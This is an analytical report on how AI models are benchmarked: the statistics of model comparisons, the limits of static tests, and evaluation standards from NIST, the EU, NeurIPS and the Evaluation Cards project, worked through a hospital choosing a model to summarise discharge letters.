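Here n is the number of items, g is the true gap between the models, and d is the share of items that only one of the two models gets right. The value 1.96 sets the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 sets the power at 80 per cent.

If the models differ on 10 per cent of items and the true gap is 3 points, then d is 0.10 and g is 0.03, and the test needs about 870 items. The better model alone would succeed on 6.5 per cent of the items, and the weaker model alone on 3.5 per cent. With 870 items, that is about 57 wins against 30, which is unlikely to be luck. With 300 items, it is about 20 against 10, which falls just short of the usual standard for significance. A test of that size can reliably detect only gaps of about 5 points or more.

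The number of items needed depends heavily on d, the share of items on which the models differ. For the same 3-point gap, the test needs about 430 items if d is 5 per cent, but about 1,740 if d is 20 per cent. An evaluator can estimate d from item-level data or a small trial run.

Tuning a prompt can use up many of a benchmark's items. NAAIMES warns against reporting results on the items used to tune the prompt. As a starting point, it suggests using 70 to 80 per cent of the items for tuning and 20 to 30 per cent for the final result, but says the right split depends on the size of the set. This would leave at most 90 LetterCheck letters for the final result. At 10 per cent disagreement, a comparison on 90 letters can reliably detect only a gap of about 9 points or more, which would require nearly every disagreement to favour the same model. The hospital would do better to tune the prompt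 on its own 200 letters and save all of LetterCheck for the comparison.

It should also decide in advance the smallest gap that would change its choice. If it would choose the cheaper model despite a 3-point difference, it has no reason to look for 870 letters.

### When a static test is not enough

LetterCheck could show that a model writes faithful summaries, but not whether family doctors read them, notice the mistakes or make better decisions. In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) argue that no static benchmark can answer such questions. They gathered 28 cases from medicine, education, software and law in which, they argue, good scores did not lead to good results in practice.

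In some of the cases, the measure was a proxy for the wrong thing. For example, coding assistants that did well on programming tests left security holes in nearly 40 per cent of their solutions. In others, people did better while they had AI help but did not keep the skill. Students may finish an assignment faster with a chatbot and then be unable to do a similar one alone. In still others, a good average hid poor results for some groups, such as weaker students who gained less from a tutoring system than their classmates did.

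Mondal and Bhardwaj propose measuring what people can do before and after they use a system, separately for each group, and again later without the system. In their invented example, a company is considering giving 5,000 engineers a coding assistant. The supplier reports that the assistant solves 89 per cent of test problems and that engineers finish their tasks 32 per cent faster. In a longer study that looks at each group separately, senior engineers benefit, junior engineers lose skill, and security gets worse. These findings are also invented, so they only illustrate what a benchmark could miss.

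The real cases show that benchmarks can mislead, but not how often. Mondal and Bhardwaj set out to document failures, and a fair estimate of the failure rate would also have to count systems that scored well and then performed well in use. Several of their examples, such as a hospital warning system that missed 67 per cent of sepsis cases, do not involve generative AI. Mondal and Bhardwaj's conclusion is milder than their opening argument. They would keep benchmarks for quick, low-stakes comparisons and demand more evidence when a system could do real harm.

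People in the same profession may also need different tests for what looks like a single task. Li, Hagar and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks*, observed a day-long workshop with 23 journalism professionals, mostly from newsrooms and universities. The participants cared about length and whether people would keep reading when a summary was for readers, but cared more about bias and being able to trace each claim to its source when it was for reporters' research. Some would accept lower accuracy in an internal tool than in a public one. A single score for "summarising news" would average over these needs.

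The participants disagreed about the remedy. Some wanted a standard journalism benchmark, which could help newsrooms decide whether to adopt a new model and could put pressure on developers. Many preferred a "cookbook" that would help each newsroom test models on its own work. Li and colleagues built a prototype with three recipes, each based on a published investigation and the data behind it. Users can change the prompt and the list of models. A cookbook suits local needs better, but each newsroom has to do its own testing, and the participants said they lacked the time, staff and validated data for it. The organisers had invited people who already worked with generative AI, so other newsrooms may find testing even harder.

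In Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the organisation's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, but on the real tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points less than Fable 5.2.

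Averaging could explain part of that difference. Lee breaks down the index for the previous versions of both models in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 points to 164 overall and set a record in mathematics, but it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167 in software engineering. A buyer who needs a model for programming could learn this from more specific benchmarks, without testing either model in use.

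The 17 points may also not carry over to other employers. The tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, reflect the needs of a single research organisation. In October, a few weeks before the November result, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the earlier versions both averaged 65 per cent. It would be risky to infer from the November result that one developer's models are generally better at real work.

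### Cost, speed and comparability

Testing on real work is expensive, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge, because people have to prepare realistic tasks and grade the results. Mondal and Bhardwaj reply that the cost is small next to the harm a bad system can do. Their argument is convincing for a hospital but less so for a newsroom that wants help with headlines, because an editor can discard a bad suggestion.

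Speed is a harder problem, because it takes months to find out whether people keep a skill, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. To save time, Mondal and Bhardwaj propose simulating users with a language model, which might play a junior engineer with a deadline. They take seriously the objection that a simulated user may share the blind spots of the system under test, which would bring back the problem the simulations are meant to solve. They propose checking the simulations against data from real use and never approving a system on simulations alone. Someone must still carry out the slow study first, and its results may not apply to people who use a much better model.

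Results are also hard to compare across organisations when each one runs its own test. Even large tests built from professional tasks can disagree. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design, but the model had placed well behind Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's tasks. Both results could be right, because the tasks differ, but an insurance company would have little basis for deciding which applies to its own work. A fixed benchmark at least lets everyone compare models on the same items, provided they also use the same settings.

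The hospital can combine the two approaches by using LetterCheck to narrow ten models down to two and then trying both on its wards. Each new letter would go at random to one of the two models, and a doctor would check every summary before sending it. The hospital would then count how often family doctors asked for a correction. If the true rates were 12 per cent for one model and 6 per cent for the other, it would need about 360 letters per model to detect the difference with 80 per cent power. That is more than twice as many letters as LetterCheck contains, partly because the two models never summarise the same letter. At 60 letters a week, the trial would take 12 weeks.

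If a new version of either model came out in the meantime, the hospital could run LetterCheck on it within a day, now that the data agreement is in place. It could then decide whether the new version differed enough to justify another 12 weeks.

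## Which standards exist and how far they are followed

The hospital could compare its three candidates because their makers had published how they chose the items, scored the answers and controlled access to the data. Many makers publish much less, and several bodies have tried to set out what everyone should record. CAISI, part of NIST, issued a draft, NIST AI 800-2, for people who run benchmarks. NIST has also drafted AI 200-2 for organisations designing their own assessments. The European Union has a code of practice for developers of the most powerful models, and the NeurIPS conference has rules for papers about datasets and benchmarks. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) propose a common record for published scores and use software to fill it in.

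| Standard | Issued by | Meant for | What to document | What to validate | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft, January 2026) | CAISI | Technical staff who evaluate models | Objective, settings, uncertainty, limits of the claims | Fit between benchmark and objective; absence of bugs | No |
| NIST AI 200-2 (draft, August 2026) | NIST | Organisations assessing AI for their own use | Depends on the organisation's aims | Depends on the organisation's aims | No |
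| Best-practice guidance (July 2026) | NAAIMES | Outside evaluators using existing tests | Purpose, settings, full logs | Fit of the benchmark; model judge against human verdicts | No |
| Code of Practice, Appendix 3 (July 2025) | European Union | Developers of the most powerful models | Methods and results, for the regulator | Internal validity, external validity, reproducibility | Optional to sign, but backed by law |
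| Evaluations and Datasets rules (2026) | NeurIPS | Authors of papers | Data, limitations, biases, intended use, often code | Whatever reviewers find necessary | For publication there |
| BetterBench (2024) | Researchers, mainly at Stanford | Benchmark makers | Design, code, limitations, maintenance | Little; construct validity is left out | No |
| Evaluation Cards (2026) | EvalEval Coalition of researchers | Anyone who publishes or reads scores | 28 fields about the benchmark and its results | Nothing | No |

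Most of these standards are for people who run benchmarks. Only NeurIPS and BetterBench set requirements for the people who create them, although problems such as an undefined construct or a wrong answer key arise during creation.

### The US drafts

Under AI 800-2, evaluators first define their objective and select benchmarks that fit it. They then design a protocol, run the tests and look for bugs. After that, they analyse the results, share the details and qualify their claims. When they design the protocol, they have to balance comparability between models, relevance outside the test, cost, and getting the best performance out of each model. These aims can conflict. For example, using the same scaffold for every agent makes comparison simpler, but an agent may do much better with a scaffold that its developer has tuned.

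CAISI took comments on the draft of AI 800-2 until 31 March 2026, and there was no sign of a final version by early December. Other bodies already rely on the draft. NAAIMES, for instance, leaves agents out of its own guidance and refers readers to AI 800-2 instead.

The draft treats the number of runs per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Researchers at Princeton University argue in a comment on the draft that repeated runs should be a basic requirement, because repetition also shows whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. They found that accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability improved only marginally. A buyer therefore cannot assume that a more accurate model is also more predictable.

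They also want CAISI to treat releasing transcripts as essential for judging safety, while the draft lists it as an emerging practice. Transcripts from τ-bench showed that agents' most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which the final scores did not reveal.

The Princeton researchers call their findings preliminary, and they are recommending their own set of twelve metrics. Repeating every run would also waste money if someone only wanted to rank models that are far apart in performance. Their comment suggests it would be better to decide whether repeats are worth the cost by considering whether a person will check the agent's work. An agent that is right 90 per cent of the time may be good enough if someone does, but not if it acts alone.

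Civil rights groups are more concerned about the choice of what to measure. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which 17 other organisations signed, draws on a test in which the alliance asked several language models to recommend homes and looked for racial bias and steering. The alliance concluded that the decisions with the highest stakes come in the draft's first stage. An evaluator who doesn't think to test for discrimination can follow every later practice and still miss it.

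The groups want evaluators in fields such as housing, lending and health care to test for two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means a model responds differently to people who differ only in a protected trait, such as race. Disparate impact means a seemingly neutral rule leaves one group worse off. They also want human checks and monitoring after release. In the housing test, people who read the raw data found invented details and faulty prompt templates that automated scoring had missed. The test also depended on a model judge that its provider might withdraw.

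NFHA gives no figures in the letter, so readers cannot tell how much bias the test found or how often the automated scoring failed. NFHA also urges NIST to "require" several things, which NIST cannot do through a voluntary guideline.

NIST's draft AI 200-2, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), describes a four-stage method for building a custom assessment. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) It would suit an organisation that finds no existing benchmark adequate. The assessment consists of "Events" and "Tools" that produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. For the hospital, a run of LetterCheck and the trial on the wards might be two events, and faithfulness and omissions two blocks. A custom assessment fits local needs better, but another hospital will struggle to compare its results with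 this hospital's unless both publish their designs. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October 2026.

New voluntary guidance continues to appear. NIST invites comments until February on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft about how much AI improves what people can do (SI stands for "super intelligence"). In *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, Ghosh (2026) advises people who build tests for agents. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026, but Wang (2026) reported at the time, in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, that the White House had disclosed neither the document nor the metrics.

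### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of models with "systemic risk", a legal category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Appendix 3 of the chapter covers how they evaluate such risks, for example whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

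The evaluations need internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result has internal validity if it is true of the test itself and does not come from a faulty method. The τ-bench tasks that an agent could pass by doing nothing lacked internal validity. A result has external validity if it also holds outside the test. It is reproducible if someone who uses the same data, code and conditions gets a consistent result. Of all the standards, this requirement comes closest to a legal demand for validation, but its wording is so broad that a developer and a regulator could easily disagree about how much evidence external validity requires.

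Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, however, legally requires every developer of such a model to evaluate it with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. Signatories can rely on the Code to show that they comply, and other developers must show it another way. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It cannot fine them for breaking the Code itself, but a signatory that ignored Appendix 3 would lose its easiest way to show that it complies with the Act.

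The Code does little for most benchmark users. A test of how well a model summarises discharge letters, for example, has nothing to do with systemic risk. Developers also send their full reports to the Commission's AI Office but have to publish only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

### What NeurIPS does with incomplete submissions

NeurIPS can impose a simpler sanction by refusing to publish a paper. In 2026 it renamed its Datasets and Benchmarks track "Evaluations and Datasets". NeurIPS (2026) explained that researchers' disagreements often stem from differences in how they design and report evaluations. It asks researchers who submit a new dataset to explain which claims the data can support, under what assumptions and with what limitations.

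Authors must also submit a Croissant file, which describes a dataset in a standard machine-readable format. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and Kaggle generate the basic fields automatically. *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026) now requires authors to add fields such as limitations, possible biases and intended use.

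The call for papers from NeurIPS (2026) and the reviewing guidelines from NeurIPS (2026) set out what happens when something is missing:

| Problem | Consequence |
|---|---|
| No valid Croissant file | Organisers rejected clear cases without review; reviewers report any that remain |
| Data or required code not accessible | Grounds for rejection without review |
| Empty or placeholder text in the metadata | Reviewers report it, and the organisers may reject the paper without further review |
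| Other serious gaps in the metadata | Reviewers report them to the area chair, who oversees the paper's review |
| Small format errors or unclear text | Authors can correct them when they reply to the reviews |
| An evaluation tool without code | Rejection, unless the authors give a convincing reason |

The rules on submitting code are less clear for benchmarks. In its call for papers, NeurIPS includes a "benchmark suite" among the products that authors must submit with code. In its reviewing guidelines for benchmark papers, however, it only strongly encourages code and tells reviewers to assess the authors' reasons for leaving it out. Two reviewers could therefore treat the same omission differently.

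Automated checks can confirm that a link works and that a field contains text, but not that the text describes the real limitations. Croissant was designed for datasets, so a complete file may still leave out the prompt, the rule for reading answers and the model judge. Reviewers have to catch those omissions, and NeurIPS tells them to ask whether another team could rerun the benchmark from the paper alone.

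### How Evaluation Cards collects its records

NeurIPS checks a paper once, before publication, but most scores appear later, on leaderboards and in company announcements, where no reviewer checks them. Reuel and colleagues try to cover those scores too. They reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice, extracted 730 recommendations, and interviewed 12 people who run evaluations or use the results. They then limited the record mainly to information that evaluators are likely to have published somewhere, so that software could find it.

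The software works in five steps:

1. It takes results from Every Eval Ever, a shared collection that draws on common harnesses, leaderboards and direct contributions.
2. It adds a description of the benchmark from Auto-BenchmarkCards, a system in which a language model fills in a BenchmarkCard from the benchmark's paper and online files.
3. It adds facts about the model, such as its size and release date, from public catalogues.
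4. It matches different names for the same thing, such as "MMLU-Pro" and "mmlu pro".
5. It flags missing settings and missing documentation, shows who reported each score, and marks scores that differ by more than 5 per cent of the metric's range.

Readers can then trace a broad claim to a particular test. For example, the claim "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" refers to a smaller benchmark, MATH-500, as run by the company Artificial Analysis. Readers can also see disagreements that no single leaderboard would show. Three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500 that ranged from 84.7 to 98.9 per cent.

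In June 2026 the collection held 101,955 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Reuel and colleagues used it to audit how people report scores:

| What they measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Combinations of model, benchmark and metric that lacked at least one basic setting | 96.5 per cent of 50,461 |
| Median completeness of a benchmark's documentation | 10.7 per cent of 28 fields |
| Pairs of model and benchmark with only one reporter | 98.2 per cent of 49,865 |
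| Groups of scores from several organisations that differed by more than the threshold | 51.9 per cent of 181 |

Developers appeared to document their results less fully than outsiders did. On 180 pairs scored by both, developers supplied none of the basic settings, while outsiders supplied 16.6 per cent. Scores that came only from the developer were most common for agent benchmarks (15.1 per cent) and rare for safety benchmarks (0.8 per cent).

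### How far the audit overstates the gaps

The figure for documentation mostly reflects whether the software had a card for the benchmark. A completeness of 10.7 per cent means that 3 of the 28 fields were filled in. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a card, so the median benchmark had none. Of the 118 benchmarks with results for GPT-5, the 64 with a card were 93 per cent complete and the other 54 were 11 per cent complete. Two of the 28 fields were empty for every benchmark, so no benchmark could score above 93 per cent.

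If the software produced another 107 cards of the same quality, just over half of the benchmarks would have one. The median would rise from 11 to about 93 per cent, even if no benchmark maker published anything new.

People who read the papers themselves have found much more documentation. Bean and colleagues' reviewers found that more than three quarters of benchmark papers defined the construct, and the benchmarks in the BetterBench audit averaged about two thirds of the available points for documentation. Those samples contained more established or peer-reviewed benchmarks, so they are probably better documented than the field as a whole. Still, 10.7 per cent is far too low an estimate of how much documentation benchmark makers publish.

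The figure for missing settings is more believable, but it probably overstates the problem too. For ordinary benchmarks, the audit checks only for the temperature and the maximum answer length. A developer may have printed both in the appendix of a report that the software never read. Some reasoning models do not let users set a temperature, so the evaluator has none to report. For agents, the audit also checks for an evaluation plan and limits on the run, and both were missing from every result. This suggests that the software was not collecting these fields, since it is hard to believe that no evaluator of agents has ever published a time or cost limit.

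The cases that Post and Epoch AI investigated by hand show that missing settings are a real problem, but they do not show that missing settings affect 96.5 per cent of results.

The figure for disagreement between organisations is the hardest to interpret. About 900 pairs of model and benchmark had scores from more than one reporter, and only 7.2 per cent of those pairs exceeded the threshold. The 51.9 per cent figure comes from 181 groups of scores. Reuel and colleagues describe these as groups with several organisations, but their formula compares types of reporter, such as developers and outsiders. The number of groups is also close to the 180 pairs that had scores from both developers and outsiders. The 51.9 per cent may therefore mainly reflect disagreements between those two types.

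Disagreement looks much less common on a single popular benchmark. Two or more organisations reported MMLU-Pro scores for 166 models, and the scores differed by more than the threshold for only six. In the most extreme example, Llama 3.2 scored 20.9 per cent in one report and 61.8 per cent in another. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, so the two scores may be for different models.

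The threshold also doesn't account for chance. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so two evaluators' results that differ by two problems are 6.7 points apart and trigger a warning. A difference that small could easily arise between two runs with identical settings.

Errors in matching names can distort the results. When Reuel and colleagues checked a sample by hand, the software had identified 98.3 per cent of the models correctly but only 77.4 per cent of the benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two can make scores from several organisations look like isolated reports, while merging two benchmarks can create a false disagreement.

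In other ways the audit is too lenient. A result can pass the check for basic settings without a prompt or a rule for reading answers, although the rule can matter much more than the temperature. Auto-BenchmarkCards checks whether the text in a card is accurate, but not whether it omits something more important. Reuel and colleagues worry that developers will present a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation, which seems likely if almost any benchmark with a card can reach 93 per cent.

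The description attached to a score can also be wrong for that score. In a worked example from the paper, the AI model Kimi K2 Thinking scored 84.3 per cent on GPQA Diamond. The software links this result to a card for GPQA as a whole, which lists 448 questions, but GPQA Diamond has only 198. A reader who used the card's number would calculate a 95 per cent margin of error of 3.4 points instead of 5.1.

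Researchers could measure the overstatement with fairly little work by drawing 200 flagged results at random, tracing each to its original source, and searching by hand for the missing settings. They could then estimate the share of settings that were really missing to within about seven percentage points.

### Whether any standard has improved benchmarks

None of the groups behind these standards offers evidence that its standard has made benchmarks more valid or scores easier to reproduce. Most of the standards are also too recent to have had much effect. Zhu and colleagues came closest to a success when they used their own checklist to repair CVE-Bench. But they knew both the checklist and the benchmark unusually well, so other teams using the checklist might not find the same flaws.

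Reuel and colleagues note that evaluators have never widely adopted this kind of documentation, and they point to the work it takes. Automatic cards remove that work and give readers something to consult, but they don't make evaluators think about their own test, which is one of the main benefits of filling in a form. If a language model had filled in the hospital's record, nobody would have had to run the trivial baseline that exposed the problem with short summaries.

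Researchers could compare papers from before and after the new NeurIPS rules, but the conference widened the track's scope and made anonymous submission the default in the same year, so the rules will not be the only reason the 2025 and 2026 papers differ. Researchers should also choose an outcome that NeurIPS does not directly check. The share of papers with Responsible AI metadata, for example, will rise simply because NeurIPS requires it. A more informative test would be to give the same group of students 20 benchmarks from each year and count how many they could run and score without asking the makers for help.

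### Guidance, conference rules, contracts and law

Voluntary guidance can address difficult questions, such as whether a benchmark fits its purpose, because nobody has to turn it into a rule that an official can check. It mainly helps people who already want to do better, since everyone else can ignore it without consequence. If the gap in developers' own reporting is even partly real, advice alone has not closed it.

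Conferences have the most influence over authors just before publication, when authors are eager to satisfy them. They could then require a few more things that software can check, such as the full prompt, the scoring code and a table of results for every item. Such rules would not apply to benchmarks that companies release on their own websites, and conferences have little influence over authors who stop maintaining a benchmark after their paper appears.

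Buyers can influence those companies. The hospital could make its purchase conditional on notice before the developer changes the model and on a LetterCheck run with published settings and results for every letter. It could also ask for evidence about its own use of the model, which no general standard covers. A single hospital has little bargaining power over a large developer, but a national health service or a government department has much more. CAISI hopes that better evaluations will inform procurement and invites procurement specialists to comment on its draft, but the draft does not require any agency to ask suppliers for anything.

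Law is the only one of these tools that binds developers with no interest in publishing at a conference or winning a particular contract. Legal requirements make most sense where a bad evaluation could endanger people who had no part in choosing the model, which is roughly where the EU has used them. Extending them to every benchmark would be much harder to justify, because the burden would fall on small research teams, and regulators would have to judge the validity of thousands of tests on which experts disagree.

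A government department could make AI 800-2 binding on its suppliers by citing it in contracts, without new legislation. This would be easier with a final version, since suppliers will be reluctant to commit to a text that may still change.
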